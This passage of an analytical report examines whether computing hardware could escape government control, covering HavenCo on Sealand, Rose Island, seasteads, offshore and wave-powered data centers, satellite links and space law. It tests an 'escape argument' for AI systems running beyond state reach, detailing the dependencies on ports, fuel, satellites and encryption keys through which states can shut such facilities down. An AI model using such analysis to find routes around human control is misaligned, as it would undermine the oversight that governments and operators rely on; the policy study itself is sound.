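Hastings and his wife Jo, a co-founder, left in the summer of 2000. Lackey was then in charge of technology and sales under Michael Bates, who was chief executive but spent most of his time on his fishing business. HavenCo had not made the payments it had promised Sealand, and the two sides had only an informal understanding that the terms would not change.

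In the fall of 2001 an adviser to the Bates family began objecting that HavenCo's customers were hurting Sealand's campaign for recognition. Lackey started hiding new services from the family, including a service that forwarded email anonymously. In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur proposed streaming films from legally purchased DVDs, with only one viewer per disc at a time. The family refused because they feared the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand. Lackey later complained that HavenCo faced more restrictions than an American internet provider.

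That November the family offered to take over the company. Under the agreement, they would issue shares and repay its debts, and Lackey would resell its services. He handed over control of the servers. Lackey said the family broke the agreement within five days by shutting him out and keeping computers he owned. He also said that HavenCo owed him $220,000 and that Sealand had in effect nationalized the company.

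Much of what is known about the takeover comes from Lackey, who had lost money and a business. Michael Bates disputes Lackey's account and says that he too put a great deal of time and effort into HavenCo and received almost nothing. He also says that he lost trust in Lackey because of Lackey's secrecy.

HavenCo continued under the family's control, with rules closer to an ordinary host's. By 2007 it prohibited copyright infringement and any pornography that would be illegal in the European Union. In 2008 its website went offline, and its web address was redirected to a server outside Sealand's network.

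### Why it failed

Grimmelmann argues that few customers had a reason to pay for what HavenCo offered. A company could keep its email on Sealand, but a court in any country where it did business could still order it to produce the email and punish it for refusing. Professional criminals could rent ordinary servers with stolen credit cards. People who copied music illegally already had Napster, which was free. Many others needed only a country with suitable laws. The Tibetan government in exile, HavenCo's only publicly confirmed client, later moved its website to a company in Arkansas.

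Payments were another weakness. Customers that wanted to accept money usually had to set up a company and a bank account in another country, and they then tended to buy hosting there too. Lackey concluded that sovereignty "has little value without commercial support from banks".

In a blog post for The Volokh Conspiracy (2011), Grimmelmann wrote that HavenCo had so many problems that looking for a single cause was pointless, and that no government had needed to do anything to stop it. Of the four targets a state can attack, the links and customers mattered most, but bankruptcy and weak demand harmed HavenCo instead.

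Grimmelmann's central argument is that HavenCo could avoid other countries' laws only by depending on Sealand's. But Sealand was a family, with no independent courts and nobody who could make its prince keep a promise. HavenCo's business plan had described a breach of contract by the family as the "only risk" from Sealand, and an unlikely one, because HavenCo's people would occupy the fort and "control Sealand."

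Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because it had too little law, not too much. When the family took over, HavenCo could not easily turn to a foreign court, because it would first have had to show that the court had authority over Sealand. Other people could then have used the same argument to shut down HavenCo's customers. Lackey himself said a lawsuit would probably cost more than it recovered and would presumably end in a ruling that Sealand was not sovereign.

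That explains how the founders lost control better than it explains why the business was so small. HavenCo had only about ten customers before the takeover, and a host with excellent courts would not have fixed the company's slow connection or lack of payment services. The argument matters more for a larger venture, which would have more equipment for a host to seize.

Lackey was more optimistic about demand than Grimmelmann. In his account, customer numbers were growing faster by the summer of 2001, costs were falling and the company was moving toward profitability, until the network failure and the family's restrictions drove business away. He also blamed poor organization. The founders spent most of the launch talking to reporters, and nobody took responsibility for sales, so the company lost or mishandled nearly all the first inquiries.

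Lackey still believed in data havens, but thought they should be spread across many sites so that no single host could ruin them. His next project, Metacolo, was to use nine data centers and tamper-resistant hardware. Grimmelmann, by contrast, doubts that any haven can do without political institutions that restrain its rulers. A government with such institutions might be a reliable host, but it would look much like an ordinary state and have its own interests.

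Hastings gave the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001 as another explanation for Sealand's growing caution. Grimmelmann points out that a month before the attacks, Roy Bates had told an American radio interviewer that he would do nothing "anti-British or unethical". HavenCo had chosen a host whose rulers still thought of themselves as loyal British subjects. In the same broadcast, Sealand's head of security said that Britain would not allow a foreign power to seize the fort, so he was counting on protection from the state whose laws the company hoped to avoid. When the fort caught fire in 2006, a Royal Air Force helicopter took the only man on board to a hospital.

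### Rose Island and the cabin off Phuket

In 1968, the year Britain decided to leave Bates alone, Italy took the opposite approach to a similar platform. Giorgio Rosa, an engineer from Bologna, had built a 400-square-meter platform on steel pillars about seven miles off Rimini, just outside Italy's territorial waters, which then extended six nautical miles. It had a bar and a restaurant. In May he declared it the Republic of Rose Island, with Esperanto as its official language.

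The Italian government saw the republic as a way to make money from tourists without paying tax. In June, less than two months after the declaration, Italian police occupied the platform, and in February 1969 the navy blew it up. Italy's highest administrative court upheld the authorities' order against the platform that year. Grimmelmann cites the decision as evidence that coastal states may ban such structures.

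Rosa's platform and Bates's fort were about equally far from shore, and Britain arguably had the stronger claim because it had built the fort. The outcomes differed mainly because of what each government was willing to do. Bates was also armed and had shown that he would shoot, which made removing him politically harder, although a few guns would not have stopped the Royal Navy.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* says that four other would-be island states also "came to grief": Rose Island; the Republic of Minerva; New Atlantis; and Atlantis, Isle of Gold. Atlantis, Isle of Gold, was to stand on a reef off the Florida Keys, but an American court issued an injunction against it. Such failures encouraged interest in seasteads, floating homes or settlements whose supporters hope to try out new forms of government.

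Chad Elwartowski, an American bitcoin investor, was one of the first people to live on a seastead. In early 2019 he and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, moved into a small cabin on top of a floating column off the island of Phuket. The company Ocean Builders had built it and hoped to sell more. Its supporters said the cabin was just over 12 nautical miles from the coast, outside Thailand's territorial sea.

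The Thai navy regarded the cabin as a threat to national sovereignty. Authorities accused the couple under a section of the criminal code that protects the country's independence and carries death or life imprisonment. The navy boarded the cabin in April 2019 and towed it to shore that month. The couple had gone into hiding before the boarding and later left the country.

Even if the supporters were right about the distance, the cabin was well inside Thailand's exclusive economic zone, so Thailand could have made a case for removing it without accusing its two residents of threatening the nation. The accusation alone drove the residents away, and towing the cabin away ended the project there. Nobody was hurt, but Thailand used force when it sent its navy to seize their home.

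### MS Satoshi

Elwartowski and his partners at Ocean Builders next tried working with a government. In late 2020 they bought a retired cruise ship, the *Pacific Dawn*, for a reported $9.5 million and renamed it MS *Satoshi* after the pseudonymous inventor of bitcoin. They planned to make it a floating community for people who worked in cryptocurrency. The ship would be anchored off Panama in waters under Panamanian control, so the plan depended on Panama's consent.

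The *Satoshi* had room for about 2,000 passengers but never took on residents. In December 2020, while the ship was still on its way to Panama, the company canceled the project, saying it could not get insurance for the ship's new use. Large ships need liability cover to enter most ports. Panama also reportedly insisted on treating the *Satoshi* as a ship rather than a floating residence. That would have meant that the owners had to keep paying a seagoing crew and the vessel had to leave its anchorage regularly to discharge sewage.

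Suppliers, chiefly insurers, decided the outcome this time. The insurers had commercial reasons to refuse an unfamiliar risk. No state used force, and none appears to have set out to stop the project. In 2021 the owners sold the ship to a British cruise line, which renamed it *Ambience*, insured it and returned it to passenger service.

### Ventures that nobody needed to fear

All four ventures stayed close to land. Sealand and Rose Island were about seven miles from the coast, the Thai cabin was roughly twice as far out, and the *Satoshi* was to anchor off Panama. None tested the high seas, where no coastal state could have ordered a ship to leave. They are also a poor basis for estimating how often such projects succeed, because all of them are well-known failures.

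These ventures also had little money. HavenCo never raised all the early investment it wanted, even during the dot-com boom. A richer company could have bought a second network link and paid its staff. It could perhaps also have covered its own losses when insurers refused, though ports might still have turned its ships away. Some of the problems that ended these ventures are therefore weak evidence of how a company with billions of dollars would fare.

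More money would not necessarily have made these ventures safer from governments. Italy used force against Rose Island, which had a bar, and Thailand used force against a cabin off Phuket that housed two people, so a venture does not have to be powerful to provoke a state. Britain tolerated Sealand, where HavenCo hosted online casinos, because it was harmless and removing it would have been embarrassing. Neither reason would protect a facility running an AI system that the government considered dangerous. Lackey seems to have understood this, since he told a hacker conference in 2002 that if Osama bin Laden were on Sealand, he would expect the United States to destroy it within minutes.

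## Data centers at sea today and what they still need from land

Offshore computing is better funded now than it was in HavenCo's day. Panthalassa, the Oregon company developing wave-powered computing nodes, raised $140 million in May 2026 from a group led by the investor Peter Thiel. On December 3 it announced another $250 million, at a valuation of nearly $2 billion, as Turoczy reported in *Portland's Panthalassa raises $250M more for wave powered data centers* (2026). Companies with this much money can put hardware in the water and so test the fourth premise of the escape argument, that a facility can keep running without things that states control.

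These companies promote access to electricity and an early start date, not distance from governments. Atomarine's *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure*, the website of a startup that designs floating data centers, puts the wait for a grid connection on land at four to seven years, while new chips take only months to install. Panthalassa's May press release, carried in StorageNewsletter's *Panthalassa Raises $140 Million to Power AI at Sea* (2026), cited limited grid capacity, scarce cooling water and permitting delays. In it, the investor John Doerr called the technology "a strategic asset that strengthens American technological leadership", a description that a company hoping to escape US government control would be unlikely to promote.

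Avoiding permits mainly frees a data center from local planners. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, Panthalassa's vessel needs no permits because it has no anchor or tether. That can be true only on the high seas, since coastal states control energy production from the water out to 200 nautical miles.

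Data centers at sea also remain subject to data laws. Picano and Niyato conclude in *Surveying the Evolution from Offshore Data Centers to Autonomous Oceanic Computing* that an offshore platform "is not a data haven". European privacy law protects people in the European Union wherever a company processes their data, and the US CLOUD Act requires American providers to disclose data wherever they store it.

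### Data centers on a cable

Microsoft built the kind of nitrogen-filled server room that HavenCo had promised but never delivered, though Microsoft used the nitrogen to protect the servers. In 2018 its Project Natick placed a sealed pod of 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, about 36 meters down, with a cable to shore for power and data. Over two years the servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of comparable ones on land, which Microsoft's team attributed to the nitrogen and the absence of people.

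Natick is good evidence that computers can run unattended under water for two years, but weaker evidence that they could do so for a decade. Nobody could replace a part without raising the whole pod, and AI chips can become obsolete within a few years, long before the steel around them wears out. Microsoft closed the program in 2024.

Chinese companies have since put seabed pods into commercial service. One off Hainan weighs about 1,400 tonnes and takes its electricity from the grid on shore. Another, off the Lingang district of Shanghai, draws power from an offshore wind farm and sends its data through a subsea cable. Reports usually give the Shanghai center's size as 24 megawatts, a figure that comes from its operator, HiCloud. Picano and Niyato list that figure alongside a first phase of only 2.3 megawatts and about 2,000 servers. According to Sacra's investment research note *AI Compute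 Unlocks Commercial Wave Energy*, HiCloud brought the full 24 megawatts into operation in May 2026. That would still be about a fortieth of the power of Anthropic and Amazon's campus at New Carlisle.

Other cable-fed projects float. Nautilus Data Technologies has run a data center on a moored barge since 2021, using grid power and fiber from the shore. Mitsui O.S.K. Lines, a Japanese shipping company, plans to convert or build a ship to serve as a data center moored in port. The ship would take power from shore or a second vessel, according to TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026). The company signed a memorandum of understanding with Hitachi in 2026 and hopes to start operating the data center in 2027.

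Shipyards are interested in larger facilities. Sacra reports that Samsung Heavy Industries is promoting a 50-megawatt floating design. *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026) describes competing projects from Mocean, Atomarine, the shipbuilder Seatrium, and Samsung with its partner Mousterian. They range from 30-megawatt modular barges to 200-megawatt concepts.

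A data center at sea that gets its power by cable from land stops when someone on shore cuts the power and any backup runs out. If only the data cable fails, the servers keep running but customers immediately lose access to them. The coastal state has authority over both connections and the utility that supplies them, and its police can board a data center that is in port. Other states would find it much harder to shut one down. To stop the Shanghai center against China's wishes, another government would have to damage Chinese property in waters where China has jurisdiction, so the sea gives the center little protection that a building in Shanghai would lack.

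### Bringing a power plant along

Atomarine wants to replace the power cable with a separate power vessel, moored next to the data center. The data center would be a barge with 75 to 100 megawatts of computing, built in a shipyard and towed to its site. Six of the 75-megawatt barges would make a 450-megawatt campus. The first power vessels would burn natural gas, and ships with nuclear reactors would replace them once suitable reactors exist. Atomarine advertises on its website that its systems "can deploy anywhere on Earth", but the platforms it describes there would sit in coastal waters with a connection to shore. Its pictures of them are computer renderings.

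The barges depend on deliveries of liquefied natural gas. At 50 percent efficiency, generating 100 megawatts takes roughly 350 tonnes a day. A large gas carrier holds around 75,000 tonnes, enough to run a single barge for about seven months or the 450-megawatt campus for just under seven weeks. A government could stop such a campus by turning back the tankers or by pressing the few countries that export liquefied gas to stop supplying it, but it would have to wait weeks or months for the tanks to empty. A coastal state could also act against the moorings, because moorings in its waters or on its continental shelf put the barges under its authority.

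A reactor could run for years without refueling. But states license reactors and control nuclear fuel, and they monitor both much more closely than gas.

Wind and tidal power require no fuel deliveries. AO60DC, a proposed floating wind platform, would pair a turbine of 15 to 18 megawatts with 10 to 12 megawatts of computing, but it too would be moored. DeepGreen Holdings, a Massachusetts company, wants to run seabed data centers on tidal power off Maine and Alaska, and its first step was to apply for federal permits to study the sites.

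### How a Panthalassa node works

Panthalassa's nodes have no cable, fuel or mooring, which makes them the best candidates for the fourth premise. OPB's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026) puts their stations hundreds of miles from shore. In Latitude Media's *Are Thiel-funded floating data centers enough to make wave energy pencil* (2026), Panthalassa chief executive Garth Sheldon-Coulson says a node looks "a bit like an upright lollipop". It has a steel float 15 to 30 meters across at the top and a hollow tube that extends 50 to 80 meters down into the water.

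The tube, which pumps the water, is open at the bottom and has a narrow section inside, according to *Inertial Hydrodynamic Pump and Wave Engine* (2023), a patent application from the company's founders. As waves move the float up and down, the large mass of water in the tube surges back and forth against the narrow section, and some of it shoots upward into a reservoir. The reservoir sits above the average sea level or holds its water under air pressure. The water then flows through a turbine, which turns a generator. Sheldon-Coulson compares this to a hydroelectric dam that fills itself. The turbine is the only important moving part, so there are no hinges or gearboxes that waves could break.

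The electricity goes straight to AI chips in a sealed container, and the surrounding seawater carries away their heat. Water absorbs about a thousand times as much heat as the same volume of air for the same rise in temperature, so the node doesn't need the chillers that many data centers on land do. In the other marine designs that Picano and Niyato reviewed, a closed loop of coolant picks up the heat and passes it through a metal wall to the sea, so the seawater never touches the electronics.

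A tug tows the node out lying flat, and at sea it turns upright. It then travels on wave power alone, because the hull's shape converts wave motion into forward thrust (GeoGarage, 2026). A cutout near the bottom works as an underwater sail. One of the founders' patents, *Self-Powered, Self-Propelled Computer Grid with Loop Topology*, describes a navigation system that steers by opening a valve to release more water, which changes the direction of thrust. In trials, a prototype steered a figure eight in open water. Driving the hull directly with waves avoids the need for electric thrusters, which would take power from the chips.

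The node's antenna exchanges data with low-orbit satellites such as SpaceX's Starlink. A user's question goes up to a satellite and down to the node, and the answer comes back the same way.

### What has actually been to sea

Panthalassa tested its first prototype, Ocean-1, in 2021. Ocean-2 followed in February 2024. PRIMRE's *Ocean-2 Puget Sound Trial*, an entry in a US Department of Energy database, records three weeks of testing in a sheltered inlet near Seattle. Latitude Media reported that neither prototype carried data center equipment, but the company says that both prototypes and a smaller device called Wavehopper together proved its computing technology at sea.

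Ocean-3 is supposed to settle the matter, but it has not yet gone to sea. In its May press release, the company promised to deploy the series in the northern Pacific during 2026. On December 4, The Jerusalem Post reported that the vessel, 170 feet (52 meters) long and 25 feet wide, had reached its last stop before heading out to sea. It carries AI chips and should generate about 30 kilowatts. The company plans to follow it in 2027 with Ocean-4, its first commercial model, which should generate about 200 kilowatts.

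Both figures fall short of earlier ones. In June 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Panthalassa is building ocean-based energy platforms to power distributed AI compute* (2025), the company expected a node to produce between 200 kilowatts and 1 megawatt, and normally about 400 kilowatts. Ocean-4 would be at the bottom of that range. At that output, the company would need twice as many nodes to produce the same power as it would at 400 kilowatts, though the lower figure may be sensible caution for a first product.

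Mocean Energy, a Scottish company, has tested its technology at sea for longer but needs a larger increase in power output. It developed the technology for offshore oil and gas operators. A floating body moves with the swell and drives a generator directly. One unit spent 13 months at sea in a trial that ended in spring 2024 and produced about 10 kilowatts. It kept generating in waves up to 40 feet high, although its output fell in smaller waves. Mocean now wants 500 kilowatts from each node, 50 times the trial unit's output, by adding solar panels to the wave generator and batteries for calm, cloudy spells.

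Its chief executive, Cameron McNatt, hopes to install one gigawatt within five years and ten within a decade. That would take 2,000 and then 20,000 nodes of a size the company has not yet built. He has also said that the floats sit so low that they would "basically be invisible" to people on land, though each would still transmit to a satellite.

A third pair of companies, Ocean Power Technologies and Stratum Holdings, has agreed only to look into the idea, under a non-binding letter of intent (Offshore Engineer, *OPT, Stratum Join Forces on Renewable-Powered Offshore Data Centers*, 2026).

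### One node, a hundred megawatts, a campus

At 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin GPU, including overhead, Ocean-3 could power a dozen of them and Ocean-4 about 80. Panthalassa may use other chips.

| Node | Power | Rubin GPUs per node | Nodes for 100 MW | Nodes to match New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocean's trial unit | 10 kW | 4 | 10,000 | about 104,000 |
| Ocean-3 | 30 kW | 12 | about 3,300 | about 35,000 |
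| Ocean-4 (planned) | 200 kW | 80 | 500 | about 5,200 |
| Mocean's goal | 500 kW | 200 | 200 | about 2,100 |

These counts treat each figure as a steady average, all of it available for computing, but wave power fluctuates. Picano and Niyato cite measurements of wave devices whose power peaked at about 20 times the average. A reservoir should absorb some of those swings. Batteries can absorb more, but they add weight and eventually need replacing. A patent filed in 2019 describes another approach, in which the chips do more computing when a large wave arrives and less afterward. Nobody has published a study of how well that works in practice.

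One node is small next to a data center campus, but it could power enough chips to hold a large AI model. An Ocean-4 node could not run a full Rubin rack at its highest power setting, but it could supply the 136 kilowatts that NVIDIA allotted to each rack in inference tests. The rack's memory would hold ten copies of a model with two trillion parameters. Even the dozen chips that Ocean-3 could power would have about 3.5 terabytes of memory in total, enough for one copy and some working memory.

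Panthalassa estimates that a full-scale node costs $1 million to $1.5 million to make, excluding logistics and maintenance. At that price, the roughly 5,200 nodes needed to replace New Carlisle would cost between $5 billion and $8 billion. Latitude Media compared the estimate with an average of $10.7 million per megawatt for data centers in 2025. The node looks very cheap by that measure if it produces a full megawatt. At Ocean-4's 200 kilowatts, the same price works out to $5 million to $7.5 million per megawatt, still excluding towing and repairs.

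### What fits through a satellite link

Text needs little bandwidth. If the rack on an Ocean-4 node produced 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second, at about four characters each, it would have to send around 3 megabits per second. HavenCo had more than twice that bandwidth in 2001. Inference therefore suits a floating node well if the customer can tolerate some delay. In one test that Picano and Niyato cite, signals from a satellite terminal in the middle of the Indian Ocean took more than half a second to make the round trip, because they had to pass between satellites before reaching a ground station. Someone chatting with an AI model would barely notice that delay. Outages are a bigger problem, and they remain frequent.

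Training one model across many nodes is much harder. In the simplest method, the machines repeatedly exchange updates about as large as the model itself. For a two-trillion-parameter model at one byte each, a single exchange over a link of 100 megabits a second would take nearly two days. Engineers can shrink the updates or send them less often, but both methods have limits. Loading a new model of that size onto a node at sea would take just as long, so it would be easier to do in port.

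Panthalassa also hopes to sell computing for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. A node could run the attempts on its own, since they are inference, but it would still regularly need a new copy of the improved model.

Laser links might ease the problem. TBIRD, a small experimental satellite, sent as much as 4.8 terabytes to the ground in one five-minute pass. A node at sea would have to keep its beam on a moving satellite while rocking in the waves, and clouds would block the beam. The node would also be sending its results upward, and the atmosphere distorts a laser more on the way up than on the way down.

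Cutting the satellite link is the fastest way to stop a drifting node from being used. If Starlink closed the account, the chips could keep running, but nobody ashore could use them. SpaceX, which controls that account, and Panthalassa are both American companies and have to obey orders from the US government. An operator could look for another satellite network, but a government licenses that one too.

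Good security adds another dependence on land. With nobody aboard, a thief or a navy could take the machines and try to read their memory, so Picano and Niyato recommend managing encryption keys on shore. A node built this way could lose access to its data if the people on shore withheld the keys.

### Salt, growth and storms

A node at sea would still have power if it were cut off from every supplier, as long as its machinery kept working, but how long that would be is the least certain part of the plan. Panthalassa plans to leave each node at sea for three to five years, then have it sail back to shore so workers can replace the chips. Sheldon-Coulson says the coatings should last at least 15 years, with very occasional repairs. The company has published no results from a deployment anywhere near that long.

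Salt water corrodes most metals, so engineers often use titanium, which resists corrosion, for heat exchanger tubes. Bacteria also settle on wet surfaces and form a film on which algae, barnacles and tubeworms can then grow. A film one millimeter thick can halve the rate of heat transfer. Coastal power plants clean their equipment periodically, but a node that nobody visits for five years needs enough spare cooling capacity to offset five years of growth, or it must slow its chips down as the growth thickens.

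Data centers at sea are hard for technicians to reach. At one North Sea site, the ordinary boats that carry technicians to wind turbines could operate only about 65 percent of the time, because they cannot transfer people safely in waves much above 1.5 meters. Larger service ships could operate 84 percent of the time. In January, technicians could wait five days for a chance to board. Lifting a heavy module from a moving ship onto a moving platform requires even calmer water. Robots can turn valves and connect plugs under water, but none has replaced a computing module at sea. Panthalassa wants to operate where the waves are strongest, which would make access and maintenance harder.

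Sending the node home avoids most of the problem, as long as its hull, valves and navigation still work. A node with a cracked hull or jammed valve would need a tug, which might have to travel hundreds of miles and then wait for good weather.

Surviving storms seems more achievable. Bryson Robertson, a wave energy specialist at the University of Victoria, told Latitude Media that it is certainly possible to build a structure that survives the worst conditions at sea, since people have built millions of ships that do. The article treats cost as the more pressing question, because earlier wave energy companies never got their costs low enough to compete. Michael Barnard, a consultant and frequent critic of energy startups, objects that a node combines several difficult technologies, including wave power, crewless navigation and corrosion control, and that adding a data center makes none of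 them easier.

If Panthalassa lost access to every port, a working fleet would not stop immediately. It would lose nodes to breakdowns, and the rest would age without new chips, which no company makes at sea. On Panthalassa's own schedule, the whole fleet would be due for replacement parts within five years. The fleet could still run far longer without ports than a gas-powered barge could, which is the best support any current marine project gives the fourth premise.

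### Factories and ports

Panthalassa builds its nodes on land. On November 6, 2026, it opened a factory in Vancouver, Washington, where it hopes to move from building nodes one at a time to an assembly line. OPB described the factory as a test of whether the company can open similar ones around the world. It uses ordinary heavy-industry methods. Workers roll steel plate into curved sections and automated machines weld them together, much as manufacturers build the foundations of offshore wind turbines. Many countries could do this, so no single government could prevent it everywhere. But a factory next to deep water that builds steel structures the length of a football field is hard to hide, and the host government could easily close it.

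A large fleet would also have nodes returning to port regularly. If 500 Ocean-4 nodes returned for new chips every three to five years, two or three would reach port each week. In a fleet large enough to match New Carlisle, three to five would arrive each day. Panthalassa expects to operate mainly in the Southern Hemisphere, where the waves are strongest, so it would need ports there or very long voyages home to the Pacific Northwest. In either case, the government of the port could detain the nodes when they arrived, without sending a ship after them.

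## Why every satellite has a responsible state

A wave-powered node has to return to port for new chips, where the port's government can detain it. Most satellites never return, but all of them are launched from somewhere, and space law uses the launch to determine which states are responsible for them. No state owns orbit, so the first premise of the escape argument is true there. The second premise, that no state has legal authority in orbit, is false, even more clearly than at sea.

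### The Outer Space Treaty

The main source of space law is the Outer Space Treaty, which took effect in October 1967. More than a hundred states have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China. The United Nations (2002) publishes the text together with four later space treaties. Four of the Outer Space Treaty's seventeen articles settle most of the legal questions that matter for a computer in orbit.

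Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, outer space "is not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty", by use or occupation, or by any other means. A country has sovereignty over the air above its territory but not over outer space, so a satellite passing over Brazil is not in Brazil. Article I makes space free for use "by all States". As on the high seas, this freedom belongs to states, and a company gets it through a state.

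Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, companies' activities in space "require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", and that state bears international responsibility for them, just as it does for its own space agency. This was a Cold War compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted room for private companies. It goes further than the law of the sea, where a flag state has to control its ships but does not automatically answer for what a private shipowner does. The treaty does not define the "appropriate" state. The obvious candidate is the company's home country, though more than one state may qualify.

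Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty makes the launching states liable if a space object damages another country or its people. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, so one satellite can have several launching states. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars.

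Under Article VIII, the state that has the object on its register "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it. The owner keeps title to the object in space and after it returns to Earth. If it comes down in another country, that country must return it to the state of registry, which for one of SpaceX's computers would be the United States.

### The register, and the contrast with ships

The United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, which took effect in 1976, requires a launching state to enter each object it sends into orbit on a national register. If an object has several launching states, they must agree on which one will register it. The state of registry then sends the UN Secretary-General the object's designation, the date and place of launch, its basic orbit and its "general function". Anyone may consult the UN's list of these objects.

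Another government would learn little about an orbital data center from its entry. The convention sets no deadline beyond "as soon as practicable", and a state could describe the object's "general function" in a single word. The convention does require states with tracking equipment to help identify an object that has caused damage or may be hazardous, if the state asking for help cannot identify it from the register.

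A ship can lose its nationality, or never acquire one, and any warship may then board it to check. Satellites have no close equivalent, because the states that took part in a launch stay liable for the object as long as it exists. Space law also contains no general right to board or inspect. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens stations and equipment to visits by other states' representatives, with advance notice and on a reciprocal basis, but it applies only on the Moon and other celestial bodies, not to satellites in orbit.

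Under these rules, a satellite is subject to more law than a stateless barge and is better protected from foreign governments. Article IX requires a state that expects its activity to interfere harmfully with another state's peaceful use of space to consult that state first. No comparable rule protects the owner of a stateless barge.

### The Starmind license

The first large test of this system is in the United States. On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the country's radio use, for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centers. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the project as a first step toward a civilization that can harness the Sun's full power. The FCC approved the satellite system, now called Starmind,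 on November 25, but did not grant everything SpaceX had requested.

| | SpaceX's request | FCC's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | up to 1 million | up to 1 million |
| Altitude | 500 to 2,000 km | 500 to 1,002 km |
| Radio from space to Earth | 18.3–19.3 GHz | 18.8–19.3 GHz |
| Radio from Earth to space | 28.6–29.1 GHz | 28.6–29.1 GHz |
| Deployment deadlines | none | four, from 2033 to 2040 |

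The deadlines exist because a company that holds frequencies without using them keeps others out. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 25, 2033, a tenth of the total by the same date in 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The FCC has traditionally given operators six years to launch half of a constellation, so giving SpaceX twelve is generous. SpaceX expects to start well before the first deadline, since the documents for its stock market listing in May gave 2028 as the earliest date for deployment.

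Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reported that the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch all one million satellites. The approval is for "up to" that number, so 2040 is probably the date after which SpaceX would have to ask again before adding more.

CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* explains that Starmind will send most of its data by laser and may use its two radio bands only for backup and emergency control of the satellites. SpaceX must coordinate with other operators in those bands, accept interference from them, and stop transmitting at once if it causes them documented harmful interference. The license runs for 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that the first satellite works. Twice a year the company must report how many satellites it has deployed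 and how many it has taken out of operation. The FCC postponed deciding whether SpaceX may dispose of some satellites by means other than burning them up in the atmosphere.

Astronomers had objected that so many satellites would spoil observations from the ground, and others worried about how launching the satellites and burning them up would affect the atmosphere. The FCC answered that effects on the environment and astronomy are outside its jurisdiction. Weeks earlier, it had voted to exempt satellite licensing from federal environmental review (SatNews, *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews*, 2026). The American Astronomical Society replied that the FCC ought to consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can.

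The Society's complaint applies to AI as well. The conditions that Smith, CircleID and Newsweek describe cover radio, deployment, reporting and disposal, but not which AI models the satellites run, for whom, or how the operator would shut a model down. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American launches, can also review a payload for risks to safety, national security or foreign policy, but that review takes place before the satellite does any computing. The United States provides the continuing supervision of Starmind that Article VI requires, but it supervises Starmind mostly as a user of radio.

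That choice could become awkward because the FCC's powers cover radio waves, and nobody needs a spectrum license to send data by laser. Starmind already treats radio as a backup. If a later system used no radio, the treaty would still require the United States to authorize and supervise it, but the government would have to find another agency or another legal basis. Congress could close this gap in American law, as Parliament could have closed the one that let the Bateses go free in 1968.

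The Secure World Foundation, a research group on space sustainability, lists nine companies that are planning orbital data centers. Five are American and need the FCC's approval for their radio links, which only SpaceX had by November 25. The four non-American companies are regulated by other governments.

### Is there a legal vacuum?

Every country except the state of registry has good reason to complain of the "legal vacuum" in orbit that Vishal Sharma describes in JURIST, although the broader claim that no law applies there looks weak. If an American satellite processed the medical records of people in India and leaked them, Indian privacy law might well apply, but an Indian court could not seize the server and an Indian inspector could not visit it. The United States has no duty under the space treaties to enforce Indian privacy law. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes it responsible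 for ensuring that private companies comply with that treaty, which contains nothing about data or software. Sharma adds that several regulators, whom he does not name, admit in private that none of their existing powers of inspection or seizure work in orbit.

He also overstates the case when he says Article VI makes the launching state responsible for supervision. The treaty text assigns this duty to the "appropriate" state, so a country that had no part in the launch may still have to supervise a satellite if one of its companies runs it.

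Compensation is also limited. Lupi and de Sá e Frade (2026) point out in *In orbit* that launching states pay for damage on the ground regardless of fault, and for damage in space only if they were at fault, but that both rules were written for physical damage. The rules do not cover a breach of privacy, an interruption of service or the loss of stored data, which are the most likely ways for a data center to harm its customers, so those customers will have to rely on their contracts.

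Even so, the two Lisbon space lawyers conclude that orbital data centers are "not in a regulatory vacuum". The laws of the state of registry apply first, including those on licensing, cybersecurity and sanctions. Other countries add rules based on where the company and its customers are. The European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, can apply in orbit as it can at sea. The EU's AI Act may apply if a satellite runs a system the act classes as high-risk. If a European bank depended on an orbital data center, the EU's rules on financial firms' technology suppliers would also apply.

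It is unclear how these rules apply to satellites. If a satellite registered outside the EU processes Europeans' personal data, a regulator might count that as a transfer to a foreign country, which requires legal safeguards. Lupi and de Sá e Frade doubt that the safeguards suit automatic processing in real time. *On-Orbit Data Processing*, a more cautious assessment in the journal *Air and Space Law*, finds that privacy law may apply in orbit in some circumstances but that complicated jurisdiction and weak enforcement limit its effect.

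The European Union may soon strengthen its position by controlling access to its market. Under Article 27 of the proposed EU Space Act, as Lupi and de Sá e Frade describe the draft, companies that do the first processing of data from space could supply that data in the EU only if it came from satellites on the Union's own register. The wording is still changing, and it is unclear how much of it would apply to a satellite that only answers questions from users on the ground. But regulators could enforce a rule of this kind without inspecting satellites in orbit, because they would act against businesses that want European customers.

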